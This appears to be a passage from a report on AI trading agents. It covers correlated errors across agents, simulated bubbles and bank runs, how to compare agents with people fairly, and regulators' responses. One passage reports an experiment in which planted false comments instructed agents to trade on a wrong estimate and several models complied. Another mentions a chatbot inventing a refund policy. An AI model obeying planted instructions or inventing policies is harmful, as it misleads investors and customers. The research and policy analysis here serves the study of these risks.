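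The programs in the earlier simulations only reacted to past results and didn't produce these bubbles. Here a more capable agent earned more for its principal and made prices less stable. The simulations included no people, so again we can only make assumptions about whether people could do the same without talking to each other.

The profits also depend on other investors' mistakes. If nobody chased trends, the speculators would have no one to sell to at £120. Replacing trend-following investors with AI agents wouldn't necessarily remove those mistakes, because the language-model agents that Ouyang and Sui tested also expected recent price rises to continue.

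## When many agents make the same move at once

Suppose 1,000 people each manage some savings, and each has a 10% chance of selling by mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 of them sell by mistake each day, give or take 10. Suppose 1,000 agents replace them, all running on one model that makes this mistake 5% of the time. On average, 50 agents sell by mistake each day, half as many as before. But if the agents all make the same decision, all 1,000 sell on about one day in 20 and none sell on the other days.

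Suppose there are enough buyers for 200 sales a day at close to the current price. The people will almost never make more than 200 sales in a day, whereas the agents will about once a month. The optimists' third premise, that agents' errors are no more correlated than people's, would rule out this case, but we can't test that premise by comparing average error rates.

### How correlation affects the total

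We can write the earlier formula for the variance of the average error as

σ² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ].

Here *n* is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's error, and ρ is the correlation between any two traders' errors.

If a trader makes a mistake with probability *p*, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the people and 0.0475 for the agents. The table shows the standard deviation of the number of mistaken sales among 1,000 traders.

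| Correlation ρ | People (10% error rate) | Agents (5% error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 212 | 154 |
| 1 | 300 | 218 |

If agents' errors are as correlated as people's, the agents' sales vary less because agents err less often. But sales vary about as much for agents with a correlation of 0.1 as for people with a correlation of 0.05. In a large market, agents lose this advantage once their errors are about 1.9 times as correlated as people's (0.09 / 0.0475). If people's errors were independent, a correlation of 0.001 between agents' errors would be enough to remove it.

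Agents that share a model will rarely have a correlation of exactly 1, but they can. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours in the herding experiment, the average error rate of 25% came from one model that got every decision wrong.

### The same model, the same information or the same rule

Agents can move together because they run on the same model and share its faults, or because they run on different models but read the same false report. They can also move together without any of them making an error, if each follows the same sensible rule, such as selling when prices become more volatile.

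Using a wider range of models helps only with the faults of a particular model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examine the part of an agent's trading that isn't a response to the gap between an asset's price and its value. Suppose 40% of the variance in this part comes from the agent's model family, 30% from conditions that all agents face and 30% from the individual agent. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.3. Adding more model families can't bring the average correlation below 0.3.

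### How alike are language models' errors?

The most direct measurements of shared errors come from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

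Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies built them.

Later results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. But *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that agreement varied across 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. On some questions every model gave the same answer, while on others agreement was close to chance.

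These figures measure how often models agree when they are both wrong, and better models are wrong less often. For example, if two models miss the same 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, they share a wrong answer on 6% of all questions. If improved versions miss the same 5% and give the same wrong answer to 90% of those, they share a wrong answer on 4.5%. Exam writers also design wrong answers to be tempting, so people probably fall for the same ones too.

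Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms and randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, in which case the firms were right to reject them. But when the models make the same mistake about an applicant, he can't count on another firm to correct it.

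Ross and colleagues had seven models trade in 64 market scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. After they removed each model's response to the gap between price and value, the rest of its trading correlated at about 0.5 with that of the other models. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference.

The remaining trades can include reasonable responses to a trend or an analyst, so the 0.5 doesn't measure only correlated errors. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of the randomness, so the correlation between individual decisions is probably lower. With only seven models, each one appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

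### Are people's errors less alike?

Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Creative tasks differ greatly from trading, but agents' portfolios and strategies were also more alike than people's in the bubble experiments.

When many people make the same mistake at once, the result can be disastrous. Jonathan Hall, a former trader and member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave an example in his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* In the mid-1990s, banks and funds hired mathematicians to copy the quantitative methods of the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prize winners. After the 1998 Russian crisis, LTCM almost collapsed and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

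Overall, the evidence leans toward language-model agents making more correlated errors than people, especially when the agents run on the same model. The evidence doesn't include a study that measures both correlations in the same market, so we can't say whether agents' errors are 1.2 times as correlated as people's or five times.

### When every agent reads the same false story

Correlated trading can improve a market if the agents agree on something true. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for an asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language-model agents, which received a noisy estimate of the value, and the rest traded at random. As agents replaced random traders, the price followed the value more closely because the agents all pushed it in the right direction.

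In another version, the agents also read eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When agents replaced all the random traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order moved the price towards the value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments the share fell to 68% for Gemini agents, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

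The comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower estimate, so this may partly reflect obedience instead of bad judgement. People might also believe eight commentators who agreed, but the experiment had no human participants for comparison. Each market contained only one model, so the results don't show how much mixing models would have helped. It might not have helped much, since all three models were misled by the same comments.

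### When everyone follows the same sensible rule

Suppose many funds limit their clients' losses by selling some shares whenever the price falls. Bad news lowers the price by 4%. The funds' sales lower it by another 2%, which triggers sales that lower it by 1%, and so on. Each fall is half the one before, so the total is 4% / (1 − 0.5) = 8%. If each fall were instead 80% of the one before, the total would be 4% / (1 − 0.8) = 20%. Each fund does what it promised its clients, and any fund that stopped selling would expose its clients to larger losses without preventing the crash.

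Investors made the same move at once well before AI agents existed. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, notes that in October 1987 institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares using formulas that called for selling as prices fell. People had chosen those formulas, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the best-known case of automated trading going wrong, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Ross and colleagues write that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value and attribute it to algorithms with similar rules of thumb. But Kirilenko and three co-authors (2017), whose study they cite, traced the selling pressure to a single large automated selling program and found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The crash is therefore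 good evidence that automated trading can move prices very quickly, but weaker evidence that many programs made the same mistake.

Kohli simulated what could happen if AI agents managed people's savings. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large American shares, whose simulated returns are based on real data from 1990 to 2022. Half of the agents also reduce their shareholdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve them after a client's portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak. The agents follow fixed rules, but Kohli based the correlation of their views on measurements of real language models, including those by Ross and colleagues.

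The views were very similar. In a large group whose views have correlation ρ, the average view varies as much as the average of 1/ρ independent investors. Kohli assumed that one provider has about 80% of users, as one did among chatbots in September 2026, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. The average view of millions of clients' agents then varies as much as that of about two independent investors. With a great many small providers instead, the equivalent number would still be only 3.5.

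Yet the market-wide selling came from the agents' risk rules, which made them sell everything at the same time, and not from this similarity. If every agent prefers one share to another, they all buy the first and sell the second, and the market as a whole hardly moves. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure was 1.4% when agents held 5% of the market and 2.2% when they held 15%. The table shows how this figure changed under different remedies.

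| Remedy | Change in market-wide loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | No measurable change |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Agents use different thresholds in their risk rules | −52% |
| Both of these changes to trading, plus a cap on agents' trading under stress | −63% |

The concentration of providers did matter when one provider's model failed. Kohli made one model too pessimistic about all shares for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when 80% of the agents used that model, 0.67% when 40% did and 0.19% when 10% did. When every model had the same fault, the number of providers made almost no difference.

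Kohli also concludes that concentration among providers leads agents to crowd into the same individual shares. The evidence for this is weaker, because switching to ten equal providers reduced the measure of crowding by at most 5%. Giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced it by 10–15%.

To separate the effect of the agents' assessments of shares from the effect of their speed, Kohli compared them with an older type of automated adviser that made the same assessments but checked each client's portfolio only once a month, on different days for different clients. In the worst periods, the AI agents caused losses roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. Both types judged shares equally well, so the difference came entirely from when and how they traded.

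When Kohli replayed real crashes with agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash became 8.6 percentage points deeper. The 2008 crash did not get deeper, because agents sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached their lowest point. These results depend on how other investors respond, and the model leaves out bargain hunters who deliberately buy when agents are selling, which could soften the fall. It also includes no human-run portfolios for comparison.

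### Runs on funds and banks

In a run, people can also move together without making an error. Suppose ten investors hold equal shares of a fund whose assets will be worth £1,100 next year. Each can take out £100 now or wait. To pay for a withdrawal, the fund must sell assets early at 80p per £1 of next year's value, so each withdrawal costs it £125 of that value.

Waiting and leaving can both be the right choice, depending on what the other investors do. If everyone waits, each investor gets £110. If five leave, the five who stay get £95 each, and if eight leave, the last two get £50 each. An investor who expects at least five others to leave should therefore leave too. But if all ten leave, the fund raises only £880, or £88 each.

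*Ex Machina*, a study of AI agents in a game of this kind, compared Q-learning programs with language-model agents. Its co-author Sophia Kazinnik described the results in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025). The Q-learning programs tended to withdraw together too early, especially under uncertainty. If staying sometimes paid nothing, they learned to avoid it even when it paid more on average. (In the noisy markets simulated by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, a similar overreaction to bad luck made speculators more money.)

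The language-model agents' choices were usually closer to the theoretical optimum. The agents also differed in what they expected one another to do, so in the same situation some withdrew while others stayed. Kazinnik considers them the safer choice for financial stability, though their behaviour as a group is harder to predict.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, got much worse results from language models. They tested seven models in two games, with five runs per model in each game. In the first, a simulated bank had 15 depositors, who could withdraw their money in any of 12 rounds. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it failed in 77% of runs, including every run with four of the models. In the second, creditors decided whether to renew a borrower's loans, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.

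The design may have made failures more likely. Agents reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then used that probability to draw the action at random. An agent that reports a 10% chance in each of 12 rounds has a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point (1 − 0.9¹²). An agent equally inclined to withdraw might have stayed in every round if it had chosen its actions directly.

Variety among agents also offers less protection in a run than in other situations, because even independent withdrawals can start one. In the fund example, if five investors leave for unrelated reasons, or by mistake, the other five have a good reason to follow. This may help explain why language models did badly in the bank game, where depositors could see the bank's condition worsen from one round to the next.

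When depositors could form a coalition whose members made a binding promise to stay, the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. The agents were the same models in both cases, so much of the original problem was that they couldn't rely on each other.

Human depositors also run on banks. Fu and colleagues did not test people, but they point out that customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023.

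### Official warnings and observed harm

Three official assessments in November 2026 raised the possibility that AI agents will act in unison. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for investors to trade without moving the price.

In the 2024 speech, Hall argued that investors move their money to whichever trading model performs best, and that once firms agree on the best design, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one. He thinks the limits of human traders are useful because each trader misses something different, which makes the market more varied. He presented higher correlation as his intuition and said that AI traders might be as diverse as people. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the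 Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on 16 November that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour. He added that even legitimate agents could speed up bank runs by moving customers' money quickly, CNA reported. In a Fed survey published a few days earlier, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system. But their worries also included cyberattacks, how AI companies raise money and a possible fall in AI profits, so the 87% doesn't measure concern about herding.

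According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee said in its 26 November assessment that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent does exactly what it should. The Committee also said that the use of agents in systemically important functions is limited so far.

All three describe what could happen, not crashes or runs that AI agents have already caused. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Committee mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control groups of agents, but its example of traders who actually moved a market together is hedge funds. Many of these funds follow similar strategies with borrowed money, and the Committee has heard from market participants that the funds' selling contributed to a rise in French government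 bond yields.

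## How to compare agents with humans fairly

Several of the experiments treated people and agents differently. In the bubble markets, only the people had time limits, and in the repair market, only the human sellers received an income when they had no customers. Differences like these can determine which group looks better, so they cast doubt on the fourth premise of the optimistic argument, that the experiments compare like with like. Pessimists need this premise too if they rely on the same experiments.

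### Which people?

The best baseline is usually the person who would otherwise do the job. For a shopping agent this is the user, and for a trading agent it is probably a professional trader.

Researchers who test AI systems in other fields have chosen very different groups of people for comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages would include babies and make "human level" easier to reach. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR instead used skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. Experts are an imperfect standard too, since these professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at METR's longer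 tasks.

Some researchers compare agents with the best people in the sample. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn unfamiliar games, had 21 to 30 students play each game and picked out the top one, three and five by their highest scores. But a top score is partly luck. Suppose 25 equally good people each make 50 decisions, with a 20% chance of error on each decision. The luckiest person will typically make about five errors, or 10%. An agent with a true error rate of 15% is better than all of them, but it will usually look worse than the top scorer. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best people on one set of tasks and comparing them with agents on another.

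Researchers also have to decide whether people may use AI. Most British financial firms with agents use them to support human decisions, so they may next have to choose between an agent alone and a person who already has an AI assistant. *Learn2Play Bench* banned AI tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, let people use a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, and on most tasks the better of them beat the average of three attempts by an agent using the same model. This comparison favours people, because the better of two attempts will usually beat an average even if the people and the agent are equally skilled.

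### Equal conditions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools. Both also need the same goal, but the way an experimenter pays people can change what they aim for. *Learn2Play Bench* paid students for taking part and added rewards for the highest scores. In a trading experiment, such a prize would encourage gambling. A trader who can earn £10 for certain, or toss a coin for £18 or nothing, should take the £10 if she keeps her profits. If only the top trader wins a prize, she may do better to toss the coin. An agent told to maximise average profit would then have a different goal from the people, and would seem to make fewer errors.

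Agents' results also depend on choices that readers may never see. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, warns that researchers who use models in place of human participants make many such choices and may get results that nobody can replicate. Comparisons in markets have the same problem. Suppose an agent is just bad enough that it should fail a test, but each version of its prompt has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, a researcher who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). The remedy is again to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and test it on another. Human participants should get a similar amount of practice.

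Many researchers save money by taking the human figures from an older study. Hansen and Lee used results from 2009, Erlei and Meub from 2011, and Struski and colleagues from 1962. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on psychology experiments, also took most of its human figures from published work, and treats them as a fixed reference point rather than a comparison with people doing the same task. Small changes to a task can shift everyone's scores, but the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over. Old data may therefore be good enough to show that people herd more when prices adjust slowly, but they are much less reliable for showing that agents' error rate is three points lower than people's.

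Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how the researchers made it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, recommends reporting how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any important differences between their test and the AI system's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against the standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The details about human participants would be equally useful in reports of market experiments.

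### Replacing people or trading alongside them

An experiment that compares a market of people with a market of agents shows what might happen if agents replaced everyone. But most real markets will probably contain both for years to come, and people may behave differently when they deal with agents.

*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) describes an auction experiment in which 1,395 people in Britain competed one-on-one against another person or an AI agent. They competed harder against a rival labelled human and held back against one labelled an optimising machine. People who overpay when bidding against each other may therefore overpay less against agents. A baseline from human-only auctions would then overstate the errors people make in a mixed market.

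Agents and people can also respond to the same information in opposite ways. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), participants chose between roads over 40 rounds. After the same warning, people tended to take the less crowded road and agents tended to avoid it. A mixed group could spread the traffic better or worse than either group alone, depending on how many people and agents it had. The researchers studied 240 people in groups of 20 without agents, and studied mixed groups separately.

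A better design for a market would start with groups of people, replace a few randomly chosen traders with agents, and then replace more. The researchers would record everyone's results at each step. If they looked only at the agents' profits, they couldn't tell whether the agents had created more surplus or taken it from the remaining people.

### Errors per decision and total harm

An agent can err less often than a person and still do more damage, because it makes more decisions. Suppose a purchasing manager and an agent work for similar firms, and each error costs £20:

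| | Manager | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 50 | 5,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Loss per decision, on average | £2 | £1 |
| Total loss per day | £100 | £5,000 |

The agent loses less per decision but 50 times as much in total. The total alone is misleading if the extra decisions are useful. If each correct decision gains £5, the manager makes a net gain of £125 a day (45 × £5 − £100) and the agent £18,750 (4,750 × £5 − £5,000). If the agent's gains come at other people's expense, as in the race to trade first, the extra decisions may not benefit anyone else.

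Error rates also don't measure how severe the errors are. If one in 10,000 of the agent's decisions loses £100,000, this raises its average loss per decision from £1 to £11, compared with £2 for the manager, although its error rate hardly changes.

Regulators already pay attention to volume. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects firms to have people review their agents regularly and to fix problems promptly, particularly when an agent may deal with many people.

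### Testing whether agents are "no worse"

To check whether agents do no worse than people, statisticians use a non-inferiority test. Before the test, they fix a margin, which is the largest amount by which agents may do worse and still pass. Agents pass only if the data rule out a larger shortfall. The test needs a margin because chance always leaves some uncertainty, so no experiment can prove that agents are exactly as good as people.

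Suppose people and agents each make 200 decisions. People make 40 errors (20%) and agents make 38 (19%). The agents look slightly better, but the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 200) = 0.0396,

or 3.96 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper bound for the agents' disadvantage is −1 + 1.645 × 3.96, which is about 5.5 points. So although the agents made fewer errors, they could plausibly be up to 5.5 points worse than people. They fail the test if the margin is 2 points and pass if it is 6, which is why the researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data.

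A larger experiment reduces the uncertainty. The table shows how many decisions each group must make for agents to have an 80% chance of passing, if people's true error rate is 20%.

| Agents' true error rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,800 | 4,950 | 790 |
| 19% | 4,850 | 2,160 | 540 |
| 15% | 490 | 360 | 180 |

Agents exactly as good as people need about 4,950 decisions per group to pass with a margin of 2 points, while clearly better agents need far fewer. A small experiment can therefore confirm a large advantage, but we can't learn much from it when agents and people are about equally good.

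Researchers need fewer decisions if they give both groups the same ones and compare the results in pairs, because difficult decisions then affect both groups. Suppose people and agents each err on 20% of the tasks, and half of each group's errors are on tasks the other group also gets wrong. Researchers would then need about 3,100 shared tasks instead of the 4,950 decisions per group.

The margin should depend on how harmful errors are. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to base it on a practical requirement instead of picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points to compare AI models' accuracy, but says that users should choose a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than having a person review it. A larger margin can make sense when the new option has other advantages. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content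 and Demographics* (2026) gives the example of the CAP-IT trial, which used a margin of 8 points to test lower doses and shorter courses of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The treatment passed because the interval was within the margin.

A shopper could work out her own margin the same way. If an agent saves her time worth £2 per purchase and an error costs her £20, she breaks even when the agent errs 10 percentage points more often than she does. Her calculation leaves out the effects of errors on other people, so a regulator might want a smaller margin.

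Another approach is to derive a margin from how much human experts differ from one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborns, and uses the strictest of several limits. In a market, an agent that passed such a test would differ from a professional trader no more than another professional does. But if the professionals are inconsistent or badly trained, the margin may be too wide.

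### Rare disasters

We learn little about rare disasters from tests of average error rates. An agent that causes no disasters in 300 independent trials could still have a true disaster rate of about 1%, because an agent with that rate would cause none in 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 1%, an agent that makes 5,000 decisions a day would cause 50 disasters a day on average.

If an agent causes no disasters in a set of trials, the 95% upper bound on its disaster rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A researcher therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a disaster to bring that bound down to one in 100,000. Comparing agents with people also requires the human disaster rate, and no laboratory can pay people to make 300,000 careful trades. Records of past losses at real firms would help, though firms may be reluctant to share them.

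### Why repeated runs are not many agents

Sample-size calculations assume that decisions are independent, so a researcher who runs a language model 5,000 times overnight can't treat the runs as decisions by 5,000 people. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that repeated runs of one prompt are not independent trials, and that different characters played by the same model are not independent of each other either, so 200 copies of a model with different names and jobs are not equivalent to 200 different people.

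Suppose the 5,000 decisions come from 50 market situations that the model faces 100 times each, and any two decisions in the same situation have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated errors, the 5,000 decisions carry about as much information as 99 independent ones. If the model always makes the same decision when it faces the same situation, they carry as much as 50. More runs would measure more precisely how the model handles those 50 situations, but would not show how it handles others.

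Traders in the same market also influence one another, whether they are people or agents. The 240 people in the road experiment made up only 12 groups, so for questions about groups the sample size is closer to 12 than to 240. Some statistical methods are designed for clustered data like these, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) extends the non-inferiority test to such data. But these methods can't make up for having very few groups. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes this point about the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

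How many models a study should test depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. A firm that plans to use one model with one prompt can learn a lot by running it many times in varied situations, though the results may not hold after the developer updates the model. A claim about AI agents in general requires testing many models, and even these are not fully independent of each other.

### Is human parity the right standard?

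Even if agents pass a fair test, people disagree about whether matching humans is good enough.

The argument for parity is that a stricter standard keeps worse decision-makers in charge. Suppose people err in 10% of decisions, an available agent errs in 7%, and a regulator insists on 1%. Until a better agent arrives, people will make 30 more errors in every 1,000 decisions than the available agent would have. People can also fail on a large scale, as in the run on Silicon Valley Bank. According to Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, customers tried to withdraw more than 80% of the bank's deposits within a day and a half. The panic spread through group chats and social media, without AI agents.

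Critics can reply that avoiding the 30 errors is worthwhile only if the agent's own errors are no more costly and no more likely to happen together. A regulator also has options between requiring perfection and accepting parity with humans, such as letting agents handle small purchases first.

The case against parity starts with the speed of market safeguards. Better Markets argues that circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price fall, and emergency lending by central banks work over minutes, hours or days, whereas agents can act in milliseconds. An error that a human trader would make once in a morning could then occur thousands of times before anyone intervenes. Supporters of parity can answer that the remedy is faster safeguards, which can also be software, rather than more accurate agents. But until those safeguards exist, the same error rate does more harm when agents are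 trading.

The next difficulty is liability, meaning who has to pay for harm. Better Markets explains that negligence depends on whether someone acted unreasonably and could have foreseen the harm, and that other rules depend on intent. When a model does something that no engineer designed, there may be nobody who meets these tests. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, but the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, quoted by Better Markets, says that an AI system can't be an agent in this legal sense. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that American law places on human agents. Responsibility is also hard to divide because developers, hosts, application builders and users all shape what an agent does. Kolt (2026) is more optimistic in *Governing AI Agents*, and considers agency law and the economics of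 delegation robust frameworks for many of these problems.

The usual reply is that the firm that deploys an agent should pay. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Legal 500 reports that four British regulators jointly declared in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. Under the CMA's guidance, using an outside supplier doesn't transfer responsibility either.

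This answer works best when a customer knows that an agent harmed her and can prove it. Suppose an agent's errors cost each customer £5 on average, and the firm could prevent them for £2 per customer. A firm that compensates everyone will fix the agent. If only one customer in four gets compensation, the errors cost the firm £1.25 per customer, so it saves money by leaving the agent as it is. Human employees' errors can go uncompensated too, but a customer may find it harder to prove what went wrong inside a model.

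Liability helps even less when thousands of agents follow sensible rules and together cause a crash, because an investor who loses money has no obvious firm to sue. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers liability and compensation unresolved even for individual transactions that go wrong. A bank first has to establish which agent started a payment, whom it represented and what it had permission to do.

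The speed of correction is harder to judge. A fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of clients at once, while a person's bad habit usually affects only that person's clients. But a developer can correct every copy of a model in one update, whereas retraining thousands of traders would take much longer. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. An agent that makes 250 errors a day will have made 750 if its owner notices after three days, and 5,000 after 20. The British survey of financial firms gives some cause for concern, because firms more often had controls on data risks before deployment than continuing checks afterwards. For the most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts.

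These arguments reflect a disagreement about how unusual AI agents are. According to Legal 500, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee said in November 2026 that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that whoever acts for you has different aims. In a paper for the Kansas City Fed, the economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that delegating to an AI agent is more than a modern version of this problem, because such agents represent the world in a radically different way.

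If Brunnermeier is right, an agent that errs only as often as a human trader may still get past a bank's checks, because it errs in ways nobody expects. Banks know from long experience how human traders go wrong, such as by hiding losses or chasing bonuses, and have designed their checks to catch that behavior. Hall's view better fits agents that follow simple rules, because their owners can at least read the rules.

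Parity with humans seems a reasonable standard for buying groceries, where errors are small, mostly independent and easy to refund. For trading large sums, parity in each agent's error rate alone is a poor standard, because the damage also depends on speed, volume and how many agents err together.

### Breeden's speech and what regulators could do

British financial rules are largely technology-neutral, which means that a firm has the same duties whether a person or a program makes the decision. This resembles human parity, because software has to meet the standard that already applies to people.

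Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, questioned whether such rules are still enough. She said that they were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a person check every action is unlikely to be realistic. She added that more sophisticated ways of holding firms to account may be needed, and that regulators have to ask both whether each firm uses its models properly and whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain agents' behaviour.

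Breeden raised several possible safeguards for trading:

- Simulations in which regulators study which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The Bank of England is already working on these with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements.
- Public-policy objectives, such as financial stability, built into the goals that firms give their agents.
- Circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown.
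- AI systems that help central banks monitor the financial system, possibly with a simulated copy of it.

She named different problems for agents that shop and pay. Users need a secure way to authorise them, especially for a series of purchases, and someone has to settle disputes and decide who pays for mistaken or fraudulent transactions.

CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. The speech was more tentative than that headline, since Breeden mostly asked whether new safeguards were needed. In April, Breeden had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

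Since the speech, other officials have mostly defended the existing rules. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, told the same committee in October that his priority was to use his existing powers, although tools that give only general information may eventually need new rules. In their joint statement on agents that act for consumers, the regulators also say that existing law applies, though they are looking for gaps. Hall did not call for new regulations either.

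UK regulators want to learn about problems sooner. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for more testing of models before and after release and for better reporting and follow-up of incidents, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. Reports of near misses would be particularly useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters, because near misses happen more often than disasters.

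Some of Breeden's safeguards would have drawbacks. A switch that stopped every agent in a falling market would stop the buyers as well as the sellers. Giving agents public-policy objectives might make them less profitable, so a firm would hesitate to do it unless its rivals had to do the same. In the simulated repair market, sellers instructed to maximise everyone's total payoff lost money.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists measures that regulators could relax if agents turn out to be safer than feared. They include registering the accounts that agents control, limiting the number or value of their transactions, flagging unusual activity, and having the power to cut agents off in an emergency.

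Limits would also help while evidence about disasters is scarce. If an agent has made 300 varied trades without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 trades without a disaster, and a limit of £1,000 per trade would contain the damage in the meantime. The limit would do less to prevent a crash, since a million agents that each sell £1,000 of shares at the same moment still sell £1 billion in total.
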